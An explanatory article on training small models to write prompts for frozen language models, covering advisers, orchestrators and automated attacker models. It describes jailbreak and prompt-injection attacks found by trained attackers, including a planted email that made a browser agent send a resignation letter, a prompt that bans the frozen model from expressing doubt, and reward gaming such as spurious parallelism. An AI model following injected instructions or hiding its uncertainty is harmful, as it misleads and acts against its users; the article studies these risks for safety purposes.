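# Training One AI Model to Steer Another Through Prompts

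## The setup: one model learns, the other stays fixed

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in response to a prompt, which consists of the instructions, questions and documents that a person or program gives it. Its output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The companies that run the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so an outside developer who wants better output can change only the prompt. Writing good prompts by hand is slow, and small differences in wording can change the results considerably. Researchers have therefore begun to train other models to write prompts.

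In the basic setup, a small model writes instructions and a larger model carries them out. Training uses a score for the result to adjust the small model's weights until its instructions score well, while the larger model's weights stay fixed.

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, tried this at Google Research on retail customer service, among other tasks. One customer in their benchmark wants to know when an order will arrive and, if it has not shipped, to cancel the air purifier in it. If the store cannot cancel the purifier alone, it should cancel the whole order and refund the money to a gift card. If it cannot do that either, it should leave the order as it is. The larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handles such requests by using the store's software to look up orders, cancel them and issue refunds. The small model,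 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes the standing instructions for Flash. A program then compares the store's database with the one correct end state. The score for a set of instructions is the share of requests that Flash handles correctly.

Flash got 73.91% of the requests right with the benchmark's public prompt and 91.30% with instructions from the trained Flash-Lite. These percentages match 17 and 21 successes out of 23, so the test set may have been small. The winning instructions set a strict order of steps and tied each step to a particular software tool. The experiment used a simplified task in which the customer states everything at the start and no conversation follows.

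In this example, Flash-Lite is the *prompting policy* and Flash is the *frozen model*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks an action in a given situation, and here the action is a piece of text addressed to another model. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The policy produces several outputs, each output gets a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make outputs like the high scorers more likely. Most of this work uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares each output with others for the same input. Nobody has to supply an ideal prompt for the policy to copy. The reward depends on what the frozen model does with the prompt, not on whether the prompt is clear, honest or sensible.

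The *judge* is whatever computes the reward. In the store, it is a program that compares databases. When no program can check the work, the judge is often another language model. For example, *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a written review matched a particular user's preferred reading level.

### Three uses of the same loop

An *orchestrator* writes prompts for several models, whereas the customer-service model writes for one frozen model. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 7 billion parameters (small by current standards) to split a problem into as many as five steps. For each step, the orchestrator writes an instruction in plain English, picks a model from a pool that includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and chooses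 which earlier answers that model may see. Given a coding question, it assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to write it in Python. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for a plan that the software cannot parse. Across seven benchmarks, the orchestrated system averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, the best single model in the pool.

An *attacker model* is a prompting policy that earns reward when the other model fails. Two kinds of attack are common. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and diverts it from what its user asked for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025)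 describes a prompt injection that the company's own attacker model discovered. The attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

Training can make a poor attacker much more successful. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against a frozen GPT-4 Turbo. An untrained attacker, given one example attack, produced a jailbreak in 1% of its attempts. Trained attackers succeeded in 69% to 96% of theirs, depending on the design of the reward. For prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% to between 32% and 42%. The jailbreak figures need some caution because OpenAI's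 moderation classifier supplied part of the reward and was also used to determine which attacks succeeded. An attacker could therefore raise its score by fooling the classifier instead of jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo, a risk that Beutel and colleagues point out.

The attacker and the customer-service model go through the same training steps. A policy writes text, a frozen model responds, a judge scores the response, and training uses that score to update the policy. The difference is which responses the judge counts as success.

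The cleanest demonstration is in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which took a program that normally looks for helpful prompts and inverted its reward, so that it looked for edits that would lower a model's accuracy on competition mathematics. The researchers allowed only prompts that did not contradict the task and still contained everything needed to solve it. The program scattered harmless-looking trivia among the ordinary instructions. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, this cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The researchers read the responses and found that most ended with the blank placeholder from the formatting instruction where the answer belonged. The prompt may therefore have had little effect on the model's mathematics and mainly changed how it read the formatting instruction. Either effect would have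 satisfied the program, because it was rewarded only for lowering the score.

GEPA edits text and doesn't train a policy, so it provides evidence about trained attackers only by analogy. People who train attackers also change which model they start from. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety guardrails, because a model with guardrails may refuse to write attacks.

### Trained writers, untrained writers and prompt search

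A chatbot can write a good prompt for another model without having been trained on how well its earlier prompts worked. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) measured what such training adds by testing a 9-billion-parameter model before and after it. The model reads ten records of a frozen model's attempts at a task, each marked right or wrong, and writes one reusable prompt meant to fix the errors. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the untrained model's prompts raised accuracy by 5.5 points over a plain baseline, and the trained model's raised it by 16.8. The gains were 4.4 and 12.2 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and 17.1 and 41.4 on PlanBench, which asks for plans to stack blocks. One of the ten untrained PlanBench prompts was malformed and scored zero. Excluding it would raise the untrained gain to roughly 20 points, less than half the trained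 gain.

An untrained writer can also make the fixed model less accurate. In a tax-filing test, Asawa and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini attempt a return, had a second model comment on the attempt, and let GPT-4.1 mini revise. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the returns right alone, 52.0% with comments from an untrained writer, and 76.8% with comments from a trained one. The test set held only 25 cases, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the drop is a reason not to assume that more instruction from a second model can't hurt.

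Prompt search, by contrast, changes no model's weights. In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a model answers a question, a second model call criticizes the answer, a third works out from the criticism how the prompt should change, and a fourth rewrites the prompt. This raised the accuracy of one prompt for reasoning questions from 77.8% to 91.9%. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It runs one of them on a few examples, shows a model the transcripts, scores and any error messages, and asks for a revision. If the revision does better on those examples, it joins the pool. To avoid repeatedly refining a single idea, GEPA draws its next candidate from all the prompts that hold the best score on at least one example, not just the overall leader.

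Unlike a search, which ends with a text, training produces a model that can write new text for cases it has never seen. The adviser in the tax test uses this ability fully, since it writes new comments on every return. Other trained writers use it less. Singhal and colleagues' model writes one prompt per task and is then no longer used, and Sayana and colleagues trained theirs mainly to collect its best prompts, so both end up with much the same result as a search.

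Neither approach scored consistently higher. GEPA reached 82.60% on the retail task, about halfway between the public prompt and the trained policy, and 58.4% on the tax test, below GPT-4.1 mini working alone. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained beat both GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On PlanBench it lost to both, with 46.6% against 50.8% and 51.5%. It lost by more on JustLogic, a logic benchmark not used in its training. Versions of the model trained on the other three benchmarks scored 53.0% to 54.4%, against 58.4% for TextGrad and 65.5% for GEPA. The full title of the GEPA paper says that prompt evolution "can outperform reinforcement learning", but this refers to reinforcement learning on the weights of the model doing the task, not to training a separate prompt writer.

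### Why the arrangement raises a safety question

Safety training shows a model how to respond to prompts that its developers collected or thought of, and for a long time people wrote most of those. Different pressures shape what a prompting policy writes, so its wording may fall outside what the training covered. This is an inference from indirect evidence. Beutel and colleagues started from a public collection of prompts by human red-teamers, who try to provoke failures so that developers can fix them. Such prompts seldom worked when sent directly to GPT-4 Turbo, while attackers trained on goals drawn from them usually succeeded. But the collection dated from 2022 and its writers had never seen GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the attackers practiced on it. People with as many tries would surely have improved too. More relevant is OpenAI's report that its browser attacker used strategies that had not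 appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacker whose opponents train along with it rather than staying fixed, found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Nothing in the training loop favors wording that a careful person would choose, because the policy keeps whatever scores well. While training on ordinary reasoning problems, Singhal and colleagues' model wrote a prompt that forbids the frozen model to use phrases such as "I think" or "probably" and adds, "Assume every problem is solvable." The judge in that experiment checked only final answers, so it did not penalize the ban on admitting doubt, but a user might want to know when an answer is shaky. This is one prompt from one training run, and nobody has shown that this particular line raised the score, but it illustrates how training for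 a harmless objective can produce instructions with consequences that the reward does not measure.

A person who read that prompt would notice the line, but often no one will read it. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a training run on 200 examples, with 20 passes and 8 samples each, makes 32,000 calls to the frozen model, each with its own piece of advice. In use, the advice for each query goes straight into the frozen model's input. The orchestrator's plans also pass from one program to another. A developer can inspect a single reusable prompt before using it, but has no such chance when a policy writes new text for each request.

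Two kinds of evidence help show how much this matters. Some researchers reward a model for causing failures. Their results, including those from the inverted GEPA run, show what wording can do to a frozen model when someone is trying to make it fail. Others reward a model for ordinary work, such as a correct refund or tax return, and the open question is whether harmful or misleading instructions appear anyway. A jailbreak rate of 96% doesn't measure how often a customer-service prompter will produce a jailbreak by accident. Good scores on ordinary work don't show that a prompter's instructions are safe, either. Asawa and colleagues checked for side effects and found accuracy on a mathematics benchmark unchanged, but a prompt can weaken a model's refusals without affecting its mathematics.

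## How a model is trained to write prompts

RLPE, the method that Singhal and colleagues developed, has a simple training step that shows how such training works in general. The prompting policy is Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model, and the frozen model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The frozen model first attempts the training questions with a plain prompt, and a program marks its answers. A training step then goes like this:

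1. The policy reads records of ten attempts. Each record holds the question, the frozen model's reasoning, its final reply, the verdict and the correct answer.
2. The policy writes eight prompts from the same ten records. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
3. The frozen model answers the ten questions again under each prompt.
4. The program marks the new answers. The share that are right becomes the prompt's reward. If the policy's output breaks the required format, the reward is −0.1 and the frozen model doesn't run.
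5. The training algorithm compares the eight rewards and adjusts the policy's weights to make prompts like the better ones more likely.

Each step repeats this for 32 batches of records. After 50 steps the policy had written 12,800 prompts, which took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The policy's input includes the correct answers to the same ten questions used to compute its reward, so it could in principle score well by copying those answers into the prompt. Such a prompt would be useless on other questions. Singhal and colleagues measured their final results on separate test questions, so copying can't explain the gains.

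### The objective

Training aims to raise the frozen model's expected score under the prompt. In simplified notation, the quantity that Singhal and colleagues try to maximize is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\,y}\,[R(q,y)]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $q$ is a question from the task's full range of questions, and $y$ is the frozen model's reply to $q$ placed inside $p$. $R$ is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the different replies the frozen model might give to each one. This average cannot be computed exactly, so training estimates it from the ten questions in each batch.

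GRPO turns the rewards into a training signal called the *advantage*. For a group of $G$ prompts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of prompt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Earlier algorithms trained an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. As *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, explains, GRPO does without that model and uses the group's own average.

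Suppose the policy writes four prompts, and the frozen model scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with them. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.166.

| Prompt | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| D | 0.7 | +0.25 | +1.51 |

The update makes prompts A and B less likely, C slightly more likely and D much more likely. The standard deviation used here is calculated by dividing the summed squared deviations by four. Some software divides by three, which gives advantages of −0.78, −0.78, +0.26 and +1.31. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, lists the choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate. The choice never changes a prompt's rank or the sign of its advantage.

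A prompt's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. Prompt C becomes more likely only because it scored above the group's average, and in a group averaging 0.6 it would become less likely. Small differences also count as much as large ones, which makes noise a problem. For example, scores of 0.43, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.47 produce exactly the same advantages as those in the table. If the frozen model answers ten questions once each, a prompt with a true accuracy of 45% can easily score 30% or 60% by luck. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging several answers for each piece of advice, but found it too expensive because it multiplies the number of calls to the frozen model.

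When all the prompts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Singhal and colleagues therefore tested strong and weak prompts on the training questions in advance and kept only the questions that were solved more often with the strong prompts. This removed up to half of the data on some benchmarks. They did not filter the test questions.

Each prompt gets one advantage for its whole text, so the update raises the probability of every word in prompt D, including words in sentences that made no difference to the score or slightly lowered it. Training can separate useful sentences from useless ones only by comparing many prompts over many steps, and the model may keep writing a useless sentence that often appears beside a useful one.

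Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Sayana and colleagues subtract this penalty from the reward, but they found that its weight made little difference to performance and that their prompts stayed clear. Singhal and colleagues set the penalty to zero. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar pressure into the reward by multiplying the number of correct answers by the probability that a reference model assigns to the prompt. An odd-sounding prompt therefore needs more correct answers to earn the same reward.

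### Why query access is enough

Nothing in the update requires a view inside the frozen model. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its weights, a standard identity gives the direction in which to change them:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Acc}(p)]=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(p)\big]$$

The left side is the effect of a small change in the weights on the expected score. On the right, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(p)$ is the change that would make prompt $p$ more likely, and it depends only on the policy. The frozen model contributes only the number $\mathrm{Acc}(p)$, which anyone can estimate by sending the model prompts and marking its replies. GRPO uses the advantage in place of that raw score. Some older methods, such as the gradient-based search AutoPrompt, need to calculate how the frozen model's output responds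 to each word of the prompt, which requires information that companies selling access to closed models don't provide.

An outsider can therefore train a policy to steer a closed model, but may need to call that model many times. Scoring 12,800 prompts on ten questions each takes about 128,000 answers, even at one answer per question. Singhal and colleagues ran an open model on rented GPUs for this. Asawa and colleagues estimated that one training run against a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained against cheaper closed models, such as GPT-4o mini. They then used the trained adviser with more expensive models.

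Other researchers have tried to learn more from each call. Cho and colleagues store old prompts with their scores and keep training on them, whereas GRPO normally learns from fresh samples. Their prompts averaged 78.7% accuracy across six text-classification datasets, compared with 76.0% for a GRPO-trained policy. Sayana and colleagues have another model critique what went wrong under each prompt, then give the policy some of these critiques before it writes again. The critiques mainly shortened training, from 195 steps to 102 on a bracket-matching task and from 180 to 75 on a task about ambiguous pronouns. Final accuracy rose by less than three points on each.

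### One prompt for the whole task

Kong, Hombaiah and colleagues (2024), in *PRewrite*, trained an early policy of this kind at Google DeepMind to rewrite a person's prompt for a frozen PaLM 2 model. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the policy changed the prompt "SOLUTION" to "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION.", and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.6%. The new prompt refers to a worked solution that nobody had supplied, but it seems to have led the frozen model to write one. On movie-review sentiment, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, from an already high 96.3%. Kong and colleagues attribute the readable wording of the rewritten prompts to the KL penalty and the capable language model they started from. They contrast it with the gibberish that an earlier system, RLPrompt, often produced.

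In *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025), the policy starts from a short task description and reasons in writing before it produces a prompt. During training on movie reviews, it began to add invented examples, such as a sentence praising the acting with the label "positive". The reward did not require examples, and the policy left them out on a summarization task. Its prompts averaged 82.14% accuracy on seven classification datasets, compared with 75.59% and 78.31% for two sets of human-written instructions and 81.14% for the best rival method. The 82.14% average came partly from saving the best prompt found at any point in training, as prompts taken only from the end averaged 79.50%.

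The Prompting Policies paper by Sayana and colleagues reports its largest gains on logic puzzles. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the frozen model, accuracy on puzzles about who is lying rose from 52.50% to 90.12%, while GEPA, a prompt-search method, reached 67.50%. On the bracket-matching task, which asks for the first mistake in someone else's step-by-step working, accuracy rose from 63.33% to 91.25%, while GEPA reached 79.16%. An early prompt instructed Flash to act as an expert and check the working. The final one instructed it to rebuild every step from the original string of brackets and not to rely on the characters named in the working. Gains were smaller on ambiguous pronouns (57.08% to 65.41%) and airline customer service (65.27% to 83.33%). The bracket and liar tests each had fewer than 50 questions, and the pronoun test had even fewer, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The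 pronoun result is not statistically distinguishable from GEPA's 63.88%.

All of these methods produce a fixed prompt, which a reviewer can inspect and test. The reviewer can check whether invented examples are labeled correctly, delete a suspicious line and measure how much performance drops, or test the prompt on things the reward didn't measure.

### How well RLPE's prompts work

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of three benchmarks and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading models from mid-2026. These models received the same instructions and ten records but no training. The researchers also ran GEPA and TextGrad, with GPT-5.6 Sol proposing the revisions. The table shows the percentage of test questions that gpt-oss-20b answered correctly with each writer's prompts. None of the policies had trained on JustLogic, so its column gives the range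 for all three.

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Trained 9B policy | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GEPA | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| TextGrad | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 |

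A small trained model wrote better prompts than two much larger untrained ones on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It also beat GEPA and TextGrad on these benchmarks, even though both could test their candidate prompts on several hundred validation questions and keep the best. The trained model's scores are averages over ten prompts, with no such selection. On PlanBench, Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead. The PlanBench test was stricter than the training task because it accepted only the shortest possible plans.

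The policy had one advantage over the frontier models in this comparison, because it had practiced on about a thousand questions from the same benchmark, whereas they saw ten. On JustLogic, where the policies did not have this advantage, all three still beat the untrained 9B model, which scored 50.0%, but none matched GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Training therefore seems to have taught some general skill at writing prompts, along with much that was specific to each benchmark.

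The policies could also revise prompts, which they had not been trained to do. When each model revised the untrained model's Enigmata prompts, the trained policy raised the score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. The three were about equal on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The gains did not compound when the process was repeated. When the trained policies and the frontier models revised their own prompts, none gained more than three points on any benchmark.

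### The published example prompt

The prompt that bans phrases such as "I think" and "probably" comes from the policy's training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It addresses the frozen model as an "Advanced Reasoning Engine" and sets five rules: don't guess, write out every step of a calculation, verify the answer once, keep up the effort when a problem looks complex, and end with a line in a fixed format. The first rule also forbids the word "assume", although the prompt later says the model should assume every problem is solvable. A second part, wrapped around each question, forbids the model from suggesting that it is stopping early or settling for an estimate.

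The ban has a plausible innocent explanation. The frozen model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the researchers instructed the policy to check whether that model "worked the problem or gave up". Phrases like "I guess" and "it's too complex" probably appeared in attempts where the model had given up. Banning them may push the model to keep working, although a rule against giving up early might do the same without banning expressions of doubt.

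An accuracy reward does not penalize the loss of honest doubt, since a wrong answer scores 0 with or without a warning. With the trained policy's prompts, the frozen model answered correctly 27.5% of the time on this benchmark. If this prompt did about as well, nearly three in four of the model's answers would be wrong, and the prompt would have told it to state all of them without reservation. Singhal and colleagues did not measure how often the frozen model followed the ban on expressing doubt, or whether users would trust its wrong answers more. Each would need a separate test, because accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same while expressions of doubt disappeared.

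### New advice on every query

Asawa and colleagues trained advisers that write new advice for each input. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't mention. The reward was 1 when a review matched the preferred length exactly and fell as the difference grew. For a user who wanted ten-word reviews, the untrained adviser recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10, and the average reward across users reached 0.94. With 100 users, the adviser reached 0.85, while a single prompt that listed everyone's preference reached 0.63.

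For work that takes many steps, the adviser can give advice repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on bugs in a software library and received new advice after every five actions. The reward was 0 for an unsolved bug and between 0.5 and 1 for a solved one, with more for a faster solution. Alone, Flash solved 61.2% of the bugs in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained adviser, it averaged 13.7 steps but solved only 52.6%. With the trained adviser, it again solved 61.2% and averaged 14.4 steps. In the published example, the adviser gave a general four-part plan with sample code before training, but after training it gave one search command to run first. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the frozen model decide when to ask for advice, but it rarely did.

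*Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to hold a conversation with a large one. The small model sends a prompt, reads the reply, sends a follow-up, and then gives the answer itself. If the conversation is correctly formatted, the reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the answer. Any formatting fault makes the reward negative, however good the answer is. With GPT-4o mini as the frozen large model, the pair gave exactly the right answer 44.01% of the time on average across six datasets. GPT-4o mini alone did so 34.89% of the time, or 39.59% when told to reason step by step.

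Because the reward depends on the small model's own final answer, training can improve that model's ability to do the task as well as its prompts. On grade-school mathematics, the pair scored 97.66% and GPT-4o mini alone scored 83.59%, but the small model still scored 95.31% when Liu and colleagues removed GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain evidently did not depend on better prompting. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the pair scored 28.13% and the small model scored 8.59% without GPT-4o mini, so on that test the small model did depend on the large model's help.

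The review-writing adviser stores what it learned about each user in its weights, so a reviewer sees a preference only when it appears in advice for one of that user's requests. Developers can read a sample of advice before release and keep logs afterward. In the version where the frozen model makes a first attempt before it gets advice, a reviewer can compare the attempts before and after to see what the advice changed. With Prompt-R1, a reviewer needs the whole conversation and must check whether the small model's final answer follows from it.

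### Transfer to other models

Training an adviser with a cheap model is worthwhile only if the adviser also helps the model that people want to use. In Asawa and colleagues' main result, a tax adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6% on the same small test set of 25 returns. The bug-fixing adviser, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without lowering the share of bugs it fixed. The paper's abstract gives the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but this figure matches the results for Flash.

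RLPE's policy improved some new models' accuracy and slightly reduced others'. It had trained only with gpt-oss-20b, but it wrote new prompts for each model after reading records of that model's own attempts, so the experiment tested its prompt-writing skill rather than the reuse of old prompts. On Enigmata, its prompts raised accuracy over the plain prompt by an average of 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, and 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 nano, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B. The best of the ten prompts for GPT-5 nano added 8.5 points, but Singhal and colleagues picked it using the test scores, so a developer who has to choose a prompt beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

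Sayana and colleagues saw a similar drop within one model family. Their bracket-matching policy added 28 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it had trained with, but only 5 for the weaker Flash-Lite and 7.5 for the stronger Pro. They suggest that Flash-Lite may be unable to follow such detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues paired their small model with six other large ones and found that the weakest of the six gained the most.

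Part of the pattern may depend on whether the adviser supplies information that the new model lacks. No model can know in advance how long a particular user wants a review to be, and the adviser trained on review length with GPT-4o mini raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, advice raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to a reference translation from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5's score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8, because it already translated much better on its own. The tax result fits this explanation less well, since GPT-5.2 was given the complete filing instructions and still gained 18 points, more than the 12 that GPT-4.1 mini had gained from the same adviser.

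## Training an orchestrator to instruct several fixed models

An orchestrator coordinates several models, unlike an adviser, which writes for one at a time. Nielsen and colleagues at Sakana AI trained an orchestrator called the Conductor, which writes its plan as three lists: the subtasks, the worker model assigned to each, and the earlier results that each worker may see.

One published plan deals with a short arithmetic question. Tickets to a show cost $20 at full price. Susan buys four with a 25% discount, Pam buys five with a 30% discount, and the user asks how much more Pam pays. The Conductor divided the work like this:

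| Worker | Subtask | Earlier results it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Work out the cost of four tickets at 25% off | None |
| Model 2 | Work out the cost of five tickets at 30% off | None |
| Model 3 | Find the difference between the two costs | All |

Software runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's answer to the user. The first two subtasks don't mention the $20 price, so the workers doing them also need the user's question. The Conductor's standing instructions mention passing on the question only for the first worker in a plan. An orchestrator can easily leave out something a worker needs, and the omission affects its reward only if the final answer is wrong.

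In the main version, a worker receives either all the earlier subtasks and answers or none of them. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that could select individual earlier results, but it did no better overall. The Conductor gets only a number for each worker, so it has to learn from results what each one is good at.

### The Conductor's training and scores

The pool held GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four weaker open-weight models. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. In each of 200 iterations, it wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, or 51,200 plans in all.

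GRPO compares plans within a group, so once the software can parse every plan in the group, the Conductor's rewards of 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one have the same effect as 0 and 1. Differences in reward then depend only on the final answer. The reward does not favor clear instructions, careful checking or short plans, although the trained Conductor used only about three of its five permitted steps on average.

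The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the best single worker on each benchmark. All models had their full reasoning budgets.

| Benchmark | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5, 99.0 | 99.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-5, 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | GPT-5, 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | GPT-5, 82.9 | 83.9 |
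| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5, 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (practical coding) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.5 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8 | 87.5 |

The Conductor scored highest on every benchmark, including the last three, which were not used in its training. However, the margins are small. BigCodeBench has 148 tasks in this test, so a lead of 0.4 points is about half a task.

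The margins grew when Nielsen and colleagues limited every worker to short answers and minimal reasoning. Under those limits, the Conductor averaged 72.35% on four benchmarks, against 64.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single worker. Part of this lead comes from extra computation, because a plan calls several workers and each has its own allowance. With five times the allowance, Gemini reached 67.60%, closing a little under half of the gap.

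### What the written instructions add

To find out how much the wording matters, Nielsen and colleagues trained another Conductor that chose the workers and what they could see but wrote no subtasks. Every worker received the instruction to solve the user's question. This version averaged about 70.5% under the same limits, so it kept roughly three-quarters of the original Conductor's lead over Gemini. Written subtasks added less than a point on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They added 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the many constraints and formatting rules in coding problems. Outside coding, then, the Conductor's scores are better evidence of skill at choosing and arranging models than of skill at instructing them.

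Training mattered most on coding too. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same job without training and only the three strongest workers to choose from, reached 67.4% and 70.3% on LiveCodeBench, far below the Conductor's 83.9%. On AIME the three orchestrators tied, and on GPQA Diamond Gemini finished a fraction of a point ahead. The untrained orchestrators seem to have misjudged which models were good at what. With all seven workers available, GPT-5 sometimes asked a weak model to do the final check, and that model often broke the required answer format.

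Early in training, the Conductor's plans contained sensible subtasks but included little checking. Later, it often began with a planner, told workers to show their reasoning and ended with verification or revision. It usually assigned one or two steps to factual questions and three or four to coding problems. For programming puzzles, it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 kept adding material that broke the formatting rules, the Conductor sometimes put a much smaller Qwen model last to check the format.

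A 3-billion-parameter version of the orchestrator learned to pick the same workers but wrote worse instructions. In one example, the user asked for only a final value. The orchestrator copied that requirement into the first worker's subtask, so the worker assigned to verify the solution had no reasoning to check.

The Conductor also frequently delegated its own job, for example by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to devise the subtasks and direct the other models. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication" and count it among their favorite behaviors. It makes review harder because the later workers' instructions then come from a model that this training didn't change, and don't appear in the Conductor's plan.

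### Kimi K2.5 and unwanted ways to score

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a much larger system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its orchestrator creates subagents, gives each a subtask and runs them in parallel. Moonshot says K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 up to 300. The orchestrator works in stages, so it can read one group's results before it starts the next, whereas the basic Conductor writes its whole plan in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding products that run agents in parallel, but their public documents don't disclose whether they train the coordination.

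During training, the subagents are frozen copies saved from earlier in the model's development, and only the orchestrator learns. The Kimi Team froze the subagents because training everything together was likely to be unstable, and because the final result is a poor guide to how each subagent performed. The answer can be correct despite one subagent's mistake, or wrong despite good work by most of them. The orchestrator treats the frozen subagents' output as outside information to work with, like a search result.

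The reward has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the solution to the whole task. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two extra rewards count.

The Kimi Team added $r_{\text{parallel}}$ to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does all the work itself. If the orchestrator delegates badly at first, it may score higher by working alone and so never get the practice it needs to delegate well. But because $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, the orchestrator may launch many of them without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and added $r_{\text{finish}}$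 to prevent it.

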